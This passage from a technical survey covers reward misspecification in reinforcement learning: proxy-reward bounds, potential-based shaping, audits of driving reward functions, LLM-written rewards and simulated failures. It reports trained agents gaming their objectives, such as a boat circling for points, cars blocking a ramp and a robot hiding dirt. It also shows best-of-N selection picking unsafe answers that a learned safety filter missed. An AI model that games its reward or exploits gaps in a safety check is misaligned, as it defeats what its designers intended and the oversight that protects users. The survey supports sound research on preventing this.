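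In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true return, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. θ is also hard to choose in practice. If the designer sets it too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

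Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a different assumption, based on a policy the designer already knows, such as typical human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that this base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a correlated proxy for commuting time, but cars trained on it learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely.

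Their bound is:

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the mix of situations and actions has changed, and is zero if it hasn't. Suppose r is 0.8, and the base policy spends 1% of its time on some manoeuvre. If a new policy raises this to 3% and otherwise keeps the same mix, χ² is about 0.04, and any proxy gain above about 0.12 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. If the new policy performs the manoeuvre all the time, χ² is 99, and the proxy gain must exceed about 6 standard deviations to guarantee a true gain.

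The bound holds only if everything the new policy does is something the base policy sometimes does. If nobody has ever driven the cart at 2.5 m/s, policy E breaks this condition, and the correlation of 0.98 provides no guarantee about policy E.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method by penalising departures from the base policy. In the traffic simulator, where higher scores are better, the base policy had a true return of −2,280. Optimising speed alone reduced it to −57,380. With the penalty, it was −1,150, close to the −930 achieved by training on the true reward. These results are encouraging, but they come from the best of several penalty sizes, and comparing the sizes required the true reward, which a designer outside the laboratory does not have.

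### Shaping that cancels and bonuses that do not

Reward shaping can change which policy scores highest, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that cannot. The designer assigns every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this to the reward at each step:

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

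[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Every potential between the start and the end cancels in this way. After T steps, what remains is

γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not control where the run starts, so if the final potential is zero, shaping changes every policy's average return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. For runs that never end, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the final term shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded and γ is below 1.

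If rewards are not discounted and the potential is minus the number of metres left on the cart's 100-metre route, the cart gains a point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses one for each metre it moves away. Every trip that reaches the goal therefore earns exactly 100 extra points, at either speed and after any number of detours.

A speed bonus of 1 point per metre travelled in any direction does not cancel out over a loop. At 2 m/s, the cart completes a 20-metre loop in 10 seconds, losing 10 points for time and gaining 20 for speed, so it scores highest by circling for as long as it can. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, works through a similar example and cites a 1998 experiment in which a learning program rode a bicycle in circles because it gained reward for heading towards the goal but lost none for heading away.

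A speed bonus can undermine a collision penalty. If a cart patrols a loop for a fixed 600 seconds and earns 600 more bonus points at 2 m/s than at 1 m/s, the penalty has to outweigh those extra points. A potential-based term with a final potential of zero would add the same total at both speeds. Many published driving rewards instead use speed bonuses whose totals vary with speed.

The requirement that the final potential be zero is easy to overlook when a crash can end a run early. If the cart crashes after 60 metres, its potential is −40 unless the designer resets it to zero. The reset gives the cart 40 points when it crashes, but this only brings its shaping total to the same 100 points as every other run. Without the reset, a cart that crashes early gets fewer shaping points than one that crashes late. If the potential instead counts metres covered, and the designer resets it on arrival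 but not after a crash, a cart that crashes after 99 metres keeps 99 points that an arriving cart loses. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits the zero-potential rule to work by Grześ in 2017.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added term not of this form can make a worse policy score highest. Their guarantee applies to a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the many newer methods that revise the shaping signal during training, for which the original proof is not enough.

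Reward shaping that preserves the ranking of policies also preserves any mistake in that ranking. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated cleaning robot trained with potential-based shaping. The robot still learned to cover dirt instead of removing it, because both actions raised its sensor score.

### Exploiting a learned safety check

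Engineers who take safety out of the reward and enforce it separately still need a good measure of safety. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. A safety check trained on examples will mistakenly approve some unsafe options, and a program that searches hard for reward may choose them.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse a system that generates N candidates at random and rejects those that a learned safety model scores below a threshold. The system then returns the remaining candidate that a learned reward model scores highest. Safety hacking occurs when that candidate is unsafe despite passing the learned safety check.

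Generating more candidates raises the score needed to win, which favours candidates that the reward model greatly overrates, even though the expected proportion of unsafe candidates among those that pass the check stays the same. For any chosen score, the main lower bound on the probability of an unsafe pick is the probability that at least one approved unsafe candidate exceeds that score and no approved safe candidate does. If 1% of all candidates are unsafe, pass the check and outscore every safe candidate, the system makes an unsafe pick at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and at least 99% of the time with 500.

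More generally, if approved unsafe candidates increasingly outnumber safe ones at the highest scores, the probability of picking an unsafe candidate approaches 1 as N grows. High average accuracy does not prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which both models' average errors and the share ε of candidates that are unsafe but approved are all arbitrarily small, yet about 3/ε candidates still give a 95% chance of an unsafe pick.

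In an artificial example of this effect, 39% of candidates were safe and approved, 1% were unsafe and approved, and the check rejected the rest. The unsafe candidates had a true reward of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the safe ones, but the reward model's errors were spread five times as widely for the unsafe group. With one candidate to choose from, 2.3% of picks were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the approved candidates kept the unsafe share near its original level, so the ranking step caused the increase.

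The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers and generated 256 answers to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety model, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier then judged whether the top-ranked answer was safe. The share of top-ranked answers judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With the same answers and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8% with 256 candidates. The effect of adding candidates therefore depended on how the reward model ranked the unsafe answers that the filter missed.

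One remedy is to keep the final choice close to a random pick from the approved candidates, using the same χ² measure as Laidlaw and colleagues. This limits the share of unsafe picks however many candidates the system generates, but it can't remove unsafe candidates that the check has approved. It can also do worse than ordinary selection. With Skywork and 256 candidates, 8.7% of its picks were unsafe, compared with 6.8% under ordinary selection.

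The language-model results concern selection among written answers, not physical control. The theory also covers whole trajectories as candidates, as long as the system draws them independently from a fixed source and filters them once. A motion planner that uses a learned model to discard unsafe paths, then follows the highest-scoring path left, has the same two steps and could plausibly fail in the same way. The theory does not cover planners that use earlier scores to refine their candidates. Wachi and colleagues suggest that this refinement may amplify the safety check's errors even more, but they did not test it.

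## Audits of published driving reward functions

Outside the laboratory, designers don't have the true reward, so they can't measure how much their proxy differs from it. They can still calculate the proxy reward for two imagined drives, without a training run, and check that the better drive scores higher.

Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving from 2017 to 2020. They included every such paper they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from specialist driving venues. They examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so they had to write to the other nine papers' authors for details.

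"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" audits reward functions with eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward function is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning that it needs a closer look.

| Check | Question for the auditor | Finding in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Do any terms reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely gave a guarantee |
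| 2. Preference order | Does the formula rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | At what crash rate does driving score no better than staying parked? | All 9 accepted more crashes than the estimate for a drunk teenager |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Does the formula pay for bad behaviour seen in trained cars? | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | Does the formula leave out an outcome people care about? | No count |
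| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward until trained cars behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem? | 9 of 10 |

### Terms that tell the car how to drive

The first check is whether a reward function rewards the desired outcome rather than the designer's idea of how to achieve it, as standard textbooks advise. Thirteen of the 19 papers failed this check. Some penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on, and one rewarded overtaking. Two more papers were borderline, including one that rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane, which is a legal duty in some US states but only a habit elsewhere.

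Avoiding lane changes usually goes along with good driving, but penalizing them discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A fuel term can also conflict with safety, since accelerating out of danger burns fuel. But people care about fuel, so a car that weighs it correctly against other outcomes can leave them better off. Few people care about lane changes for their own sake, so a car that gives up safety to avoid one gains nothing of value.

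Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping. None of them separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping. One of those two, a racing-game paper by Jaritz and colleagues, reported that the reward led its cars to stay near the centre of the track instead of taking the fastest line (the mild loophole in the table). Most of the eight papers evaluated their trained cars by measures other than return, so a reader can't easily tell whether a collision came from the reward or from incomplete training.

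### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues chose two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers (in the tenth, collisions cannot happen), and the crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions.

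The next table shows five of the nine. They come from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA; the city car by Chen and colleagues described earlier; a 2020 system that picks manoeuvres for a motion planner; a 2018 study of turns at intersections; and LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds.

| Reward function | Assumed route | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA paper | 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
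| Chen and colleagues | 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Manoeuvre system | 1 km | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Intersection turns | 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | 40 m | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(The audit's appendix prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but its formula and the break-even rate it reports both correspond to about −2,342.)

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which ranges from 0 to 1 in the audit's interpretation. Wrecking the car therefore lowers the score by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Moving fully into the other lane subtracts 2 points, which is 100,000 times more. Chen and colleagues' crash penalty of 10 would have to exceed about 660 for the parked car to score higher, even on this short route.

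The manoeuvre system has the opposite problem. Its crash penalty is 50, but a stationary car with a desired speed of 60 km/h loses about 17 points every second. This result is less certain than the others because the learned policy sets the desired speed, and the audit assumes that it stays at 60 km/h while the car is parked. If the policy lowered it to 10 km/h, the same formula would give about 1,290 for staying parked, more than for either crashing or completing the trip. The choice of assumption therefore changes the qualitative result for this formula, although Knox and colleagues expected that it would not.

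A well-trained car can still learn to avoid crashes under a formula that fails the check, because most of these rewards score a completed trip about twice as high as a crash halfway. The wrong order matters when the realistic alternative to taking a risk is to stay put. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of an obstacle blocking the road, where the accumulated penalty for waiting can exceed the penalty for driving into it.

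One of the seven failures was the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say readers should not judge by real-world safety standards. Without it, six of the remaining eight failed.

### How many crashes a reward function accepts

A reward function can rank these two drives correctly and still tolerate a great deal of danger. The third check measures how much. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 1 point per km, a crash halfway costs 20 points, and a parked car scores 0. A successful trip returns 10, and a trip that ends in a crash returns 5 − 20 = −15. If a share p of trips succeeds, driving and staying parked score the same when

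10p − 15(1 − p) = 0

The break-even success rate, or indifference point, is p = 0.6. At that rate, the car completes 1.5 trips for every crash. It covers 15 km on the completed trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash, so the designer has accepted one crash per 20 km.

With a penalty of 3, a trip that ends in a crash scores 5 − 3 = 2. Driving then outscores parking even if every trip ends in a crash, so there is no break-even crash rate. The same is true of seven of the nine audited formulas.

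The other two have break-even rates of 83% for the intersection turns and 96% for LeTS-Drive, or one crash per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km on their short routes. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 crash roughly once per 2,000 km, by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for the added risk from being drunk. Even LeTS-Drive's break-even point therefore allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometer. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a simulator counts every bump and people don't report them all to the police, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

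In the 10 km example, the car gains 1 point per km, so the break-even distance in kilometres equals the crash penalty in points. The penalty would have to be about 2,000 to match the drunk teenager and about 75,000 to match a sober one.

The break-even point also depends on how many points a parked car loses. LeTS-Drive deducts 1 point per second, and the audit stops counting at 120 seconds. If the car could refuse the trip and score 0, driving would never be the better choice, because even a successful trip scores −31.4.

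### The case for lenient penalties

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because a car that is still learning to drive may respond to a heavy penalty by staying still. By this reasoning, a reward function used for training should not have to meet human safety standards.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or add reward shaping openly and rigorously. They add that no fixed low penalty solves the problem, because the penalty needed to discourage crashes without discouraging driving rises as the car improves. They suggest writing down the true penalty first, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it to the true value, so that the final reward function ranks policies as intended. The reasoning seems sound, but they did not test the method, and they list a demonstration as future work.

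One suggestion for setting the true penalty is to express every reward term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that agencies use to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. If a trip is worth $10 to its passenger, and death is the only harm considered, the break-even risk is about one death per 1.16 million trips. Other terms, even progress, are harder to convert. For example, a formula that rewards the share of the route covered gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

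### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had followed roughly the same steps of writing a weighted sum of reward terms, training a car on it, watching the result, and changing the weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. This probably explains why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since the designers would have noticed a car driving in circles and fixed the formula.

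Tuning a reward function by checking it against training runs fits it to one learning algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training. Designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a formula, and a longer run optimises the proxy harder than any of the runs they used to check it. Knox and colleagues accept this kind of tuning in two cases: when the designer is openly adjusting a shaping term, and when the designer learns something new about the task from the car's behaviour.

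Checks 5 and 6 concern the terms in the reward function. A function fails check 5 if it omits passenger comfort, and check 6 if it penalises both collisions and repair bills. Penalising both counts damage to the car twice, which makes it harder to see how much weight the function gives to harm to people.

### From 19 papers to the wider field

The audit covers rewards used in research. Companies that run driverless taxis do not publish their objectives, so the audit can't show how commercial cars weigh a crash against a delay. A formula can also look less safe than the full system if, as in *Mosaic*, a filter removes unsafe paths first.

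Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed a broader set of driving rewards in 2024 and found similar problems. Many formulas omit comfort entirely. Two penalise hard braking, which can conflict with avoiding a collision. Formulas with a target speed often set it to the speed limit regardless of traffic or weather. None strictly enforces the limit or adapts to the driving context.

They also object that most of the papers add up their terms without weights, which they say sets no priority among the aims. This criticism goes too far, because the size of each term acts as a weight. LeTS-Drive uses an unweighted sum, yet its penalty of at least 500 points per collision made its formula the most cautious in the earlier audit. The CARLA paper does use explicit weights, including the 0.00002 on damage. An auditor has to calculate returns to find out which aim takes priority.

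Abouelazm and colleagues consider the eight checks too laborious for driving. They argue that the domain is too complex to work out by hand whether a formula encourages some undesired behaviour, and they call for automatic validation, perhaps starting from programs that search for critical traffic scenarios. Their objection is fair for loopholes, which can arise in any situation. It is weaker for the second and third checks, which need only a few lines of arithmetic and revealed the most serious errors.

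*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the preference check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a formula's ranking of a set of drives matches a person's. The score is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of drives, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0.6 if they agree on 80% of pairs and there are no ties. With 500 drives there are 124,750 pairs, so a formula could rank a few crashes badly wrong and still score close to 1. The score is useful for comparing formulas, but it doesn't replace checking the pairs that matter most.

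### Reward functions written by language models

Language models now do some of the reward design. *LearningFlow* (2025) uses them to write and revise rewards for urban driving during training. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a similar system, Revolve, in which a model writes candidate reward functions as Python code. An evolutionary search then keeps those that do best on a small set of human-annotated drives. *DriveMind* warns that the code can be invalid or fit those few drives too closely.

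In most of these systems, a model writes a reward, a program trains a policy on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots and found that most of the rewards were weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients.

Two of its authors also watched recordings of the trained robots and judged whether they completed their tasks. One robot, which was supposed to scratch a patient's itch, earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Video doesn't show contact force, and the raters' judgements correlated only weakly with the benchmark score on these assistive tasks (0.36, against 0.78 for simpler manipulation). Two raters provide only thin evidence about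 human judgement, but the force was measured. A reader could at least have checked whether the formula includes force, which is the missing-attribute check.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) audited rewards written by language models for small grid worlds and simulated robots. Two faults recurred. Some rewards contained errors about the environment's interface, such as mixed-up action codes, and these errors stopped when the prompt specified the interface in full. Others gave small rewards at every step, which added up until they outweighed the reward for finishing. In a task that required the program to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the model's reward gave 0.02 points for each step forward. The program learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. In a task that required crossing a gap in a lava field, rewards written in a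 single attempt lowered the average success rate from 64% to 38%, although results varied widely between runs.

Wang and colleagues also tried automatic warnings, which are relevant to the call for automatic validation. Their main rule flagged any program that earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. It caught the circling, but it also flagged rewards that worked. On one task, success rose from 71% to 100% over three runs when they switched the rule off. On two locomotion tasks that had no criterion for success, the rule fired in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful reward terms.

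Giving a language model a more detailed prompt doesn't reliably improve the reward function it writes. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for highway driving, insulin dosing and pandemic rules, then measured how well they agreed with the known true rewards. Even with an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often wrote a formula no better aligned than one written with no description. They got better results by having language models propose the terms and then fitting the weights to preferences between imagined outcomes, such as a slower trip with fewer near misses and a faster one with more.

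In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) also fit weights to such comparisons, choosing each question to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. The designer first keeps asking why each aim matters until only basic aims remain, so "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort", and then picks something measurable for each. The choice of measure can still reintroduce the original problem. Their driving example measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian loses only about 5% of its speed, so braking hard to avoid the pedestrian could score worse than hitting them.

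## Simulation experiments that produce the failure

In simulation experiments, researchers write both the true objective and the proxy, so they can train a controller on the proxy and score it on both. This shows how the trained controller behaves, which can't be learned from an audit that finds the formula ranks a crash above a parked car.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, and the researchers had assumed the score would reflect progress well enough. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went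 the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

The points for targets, like the speed bonus that made the warehouse cart circle, do not cancel out over a loop. OpenAI adds that a boat could not score as much by completing the course normally, so training the program better on the same score would not have fixed the problem.

### Traffic, lockdowns and insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied the problem more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained programs on faulty proxies in several simulators and varied how capable the programs were. They distinguished three kinds of fault, which are easy to picture in a traffic system meant to shorten journeys without harsh acceleration:

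- **Wrong weights:** the proxy measures the right things but penalises harsh acceleration too little.
- **Wrong measure:** the proxy uses average speed in place of journey time.
- **Wrong scope:** the proxy measures traffic only on the highway, so queues on side streets cost nothing.

Later researchers have reused three of the tasks. The table takes the objectives and weights from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) and the descriptions of behaviour from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025).

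| Task | Proxy objective (weights) | True objective | Behaviour after training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control a fleet of automated cars where a ramp joins a highway | Average speed (1), acceleration (1), gap to the car in front (0.1) | The same, with commuting time in place of speed | The cars block the ramp so that others can't merge |
| Tighten or relax pandemic restrictions | Infections (10), strictness (0.1), abrupt changes (0.01) | The same, plus political cost (10) | Restrictions stay strict even when infections are low |
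| Dose insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk from high or low blood glucose | The controller sacrifices the patient's health to save money |

The insulin task is the closest to the failure this reference describes, because a secondary aim, saving money, overrides the patient's safety. In the traffic task, the harm is lost time. The pandemic proxy penalizes strict lockdowns, but this penalty has only a hundredth of the weight given to infections. Because the proxy also omits political consequences, very little restrains the controller.

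Pan and colleagues originally set up the insulin task the other way round, with health risk as the proxy and the patient's costs as part of the true objective. The same simulator can therefore show a controller neglecting either cost or health, depending on which objective the researchers call true. In a study of language models that write rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used two true objectives for each of the three tasks. The experiments measure the gap between two formulas exactly, but people still have to decide which formula expresses what they want.

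Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy reward in their traffic task tracked the true reward until a program optimised the proxy. They found the same pattern in their pandemic and insulin tasks. The later studies reproduced the effect, but they used the same simulators and much the same rewards, so they do not show that it is common elsewhere.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried to repair the proxies. They paired runs of the proxy-trained policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and a simulated judge picked the better run in each pair. A neural network then learned a correction to add to the proxy. They designed the training to favor corrections that lowered the reward for bad runs over ones that raised it for good runs. After several rounds, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in every task. This took fewer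 comparisons than most rival methods needed, including learning a whole reward function from scratch.

This suggests that a bad proxy can be mostly right, with serious errors in only a few kinds of behaviour. However, the judge's answers came from the true objective with some random error added. In practice, a designer would have to ask people, who might not notice the same faults.

### Larger networks and sudden changes

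Pan and colleagues varied four things that affect a controller's capability: the size of its neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the noise in its observations. More capable controllers often earned a higher proxy return but a lower true return. In some cases the true return dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the controller had switched to different behaviour. In the traffic task, for example, smaller networks learned to merge the automated cars into traffic, while larger ones learned to hold them still.

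A smooth increase in capability could produce such a jump, as in this example with made-up numbers. Suppose 40 cars are on a highway and 10 are waiting on the ramp. Each car needs to travel 1 km, and admitting even a few from the ramp disrupts the flow.

| Ramp cars admitted | Speed on the highway | Average speed of all 50 cars | Average journey time, counting ten minutes for cars still waiting |
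|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 m/s | 12 m/s | 83 s |
| 5 | 13 m/s | 11.7 m/s | 129 s |
| 0 | 20 m/s | 16 m/s | 160 s |

If a controller starts by admitting every car and makes small changes, the average speed falls from 12 to 11.7 m/s, and the controller goes back to admitting every car. A controller that explores more widely will try blocking the ramp completely, which raises the average speed to 16 m/s. It will then switch to blocking, and the average journey time will nearly double. An engineer who tested only the weaker controller would see no trend towards blocking.

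The jump here comes from improving the optimiser while the objective stays the same. With the cart's three policies, a similar jump came from changing the weight on risk.

Longer training has mixed effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used their repaired rewards to train new policies for longer than they had during the repair. The true return stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, it was near its best at the original training length and then fell. They advise training a new policy for about as long as the policies used in the repair. This is sensible, but it means the repaired reward is safe only with a particular amount of training.

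### Detecting a misaligned policy

Because a sudden change comes without warning, Pan and colleagues proposed detecting bad policies directly. The detector receives one policy that the designers trust and another of unknown quality, and classifies the second as misaligned or not. Their baseline detectors measured how differently the two policies chose actions. No single detector did best on every task, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

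A more basic problem is that such a detector measures only how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so it can also flag a policy that drives much better. To avoid rejecting the better policy, someone has to judge whether the difference is an improvement, which again requires the true objective or a person who can recognise good behaviour.

Training methods that keep a policy close to a trusted one use a similar detector. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from those of the trusted policy. If the new policy did something the trusted policy never does, a perfect discriminator's estimate of the difference would grow without limit, and so would the penalty.

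Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with this method still showed unfamiliar behaviour. The discriminator's estimates were poor because it had received only a few updates in each round of training. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the unfamiliar behaviour. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, though, the discriminator detected no unfamiliar behaviour from any policy. Liu and colleagues say the network may still not have been fully trained, or may have been unable to recognise rare events. The rare events it may have missed are the ones that matter most for safety.

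Liu and colleagues also developed a diagnostic that may be more useful to designers. It calculates which weights on the known reward terms would make a trained policy score worst, provided the resulting reward still fits the proxy's assumed correlation with the true objective. A large weight marks a term that the policy may be neglecting. The diagnostic can only identify terms on the designer's list. When they scored policies with terms absent from training, the version of their method that relied on a list of terms lost some of its advantage.

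### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Osei's cleaning gridworld, published in October 2026, is much smaller, so the gap is easy to inspect. The world has 25 cells, four pieces of dirt and one bin. At each of 40 steps, the robot can move, vacuum, or cover the dirt beneath it with a rug. It can carry one piece of dirt at a time. The proxy counts cells that look clean to a cheap sensor, while the true objective counts pieces of dirt delivered to the bin.

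Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt reached a sensor score of 24 every time and delivered nothing. The policy that cleaned properly averaged a sensor score of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. Rewarding the sensor score therefore gives a learning program almost no incentive to clean properly, and covering dirt takes one action while delivering it takes a long sequence of actions.

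The robot learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. After 500 training runs on the proxy, its final policy reached a sensor score of 23 with two covered pieces and no deliveries.

The constrained variant subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 more if the robot was still carrying a piece at the end. Its final policy covered nothing, delivered two pieces and reached the same sensor score of 23. Despite its name, the variant uses a weighted sum, because the penalty has a fixed weight and the training enforces no limit. Covering a piece raises the sensor score by 1, so any penalty above 1 makes covering it a net loss.

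Besides having the penalty, the constrained robot trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 recorded runs of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote those recordings, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the original robot. The penalty removed the reason to hide dirt, but the robot seems to have needed the recordings to learn what to do instead. Ten years earlier, OpenAI had suggested learning from human demonstrations as a remedy for the CoastRunners problem.

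Osei also proves an exact relation for this world:

rise in sensor score = deliveries + pieces covered + piece still carried at the end

If a hard limit held the last two items to at most K, deliveries in every run would be at least the rise in sensor score minus K. With K at zero, a rise of 3 would guarantee at least three deliveries. Osei did not train this version. A robot that never touches the dirt would also keep to the limit, with no rise in score and no deliveries.

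The reported figures are not entirely consistent. Both robots finish with a sensor score of 23 on the same layout, yet the score rises by 2 for one and 3 for the other. The paper says the constrained policy neither hides nor abandons dirt, but it also reports a cost of 1 with nothing covered. By the paper's definition, that cost must come from a piece the robot still holds at the end.

Discounting may help explain the leftover piece. The robot's discount factor was 0.95 per step, so a 2-point penalty that is 14 or more steps away counts as less than 1 point. Ignoring the extra shaping reward, a robot that picks up dirt at least 14 steps before the penalty and never delivers it scores better than one that leaves the dirt on the floor. Delivering it would score better still, but this robot had not learned an efficient route to the bin for every piece.

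### Changing the weights in driving simulators

Most of these experiments change what the objective measures, but *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) changes only the weights of the reward terms. Its simulated car is in oversteer, a skid in which the rear tyres lose grip, and has to regain control without hitting an obstacle. The reward has a safety term, a progress term and auxiliary terms that help stabilise the car. The researchers changed one weight at a time, kept the other training settings the same, and tested each policy on 100 runs.

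| Weights on safety, progress and auxiliary terms | Safety's share of the total weight | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 (original) | 67% | 81.8% |
| 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 75% | Lower |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 | 73% | Lower |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 73% | Lowest |

All three changes increased safety's share of the total weight and made the car less successful at avoiding the accident. The researchers suggest that a heavy safety penalty makes the car too cautious during the skid, and that it needs some incentive to move forward to complete the manoeuvre. Secondary terms can thus contribute to safety, so reducing their weights doesn't necessarily make a controller safer. The size of the effect is less certain. With 100 runs and a success rate near 80%, a drop of less than about 8 percentage points could easily be chance. The success rate also doesn't distinguish collisions from other kinds of failure.

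*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) counts collisions separately, but it varies which terms are in the reward instead of the weight on speed. In lighter traffic, adding terms to the simplest reward reduced the share of runs with a collision from 42.5% to 35.5%. In traffic twice as dense, the same terms made no real difference (61.9% before and 62.7% after), so a designer who tested them only in lighter traffic would have expected an improvement that didn't carry over. The complete reward, with all of its risk terms, lowered the rate in dense traffic to 38.8%. Even the best of these policies crashed far too often for a real road, so the experiment compares reward designs only among policies that drive poorly.

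Neither experiment gives a curve of collisions against the weight on speed, but the break-even calculation from the audits can show the trade-off in a simpler task. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (2018), Pham, De Magistris and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a target in a maze. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the target and loses 10 for hitting the boundary or falling into a hole, and either event ends the run. It also loses 0.01 points per step, plus 0.01 times its distance from the target.

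If the target is 1 unit away, standing still for the full 100 steps costs 2 points. Ignoring discounting and the small step costs of a completed trip, moving and standing still score the same when

10p − F(1 − p) = −2

where p is the chance of reaching the target and F is the penalty for failure.

| Penalty F | Chance of success needed before moving is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 10 (the penalty used) | 40% |
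| 50 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% |

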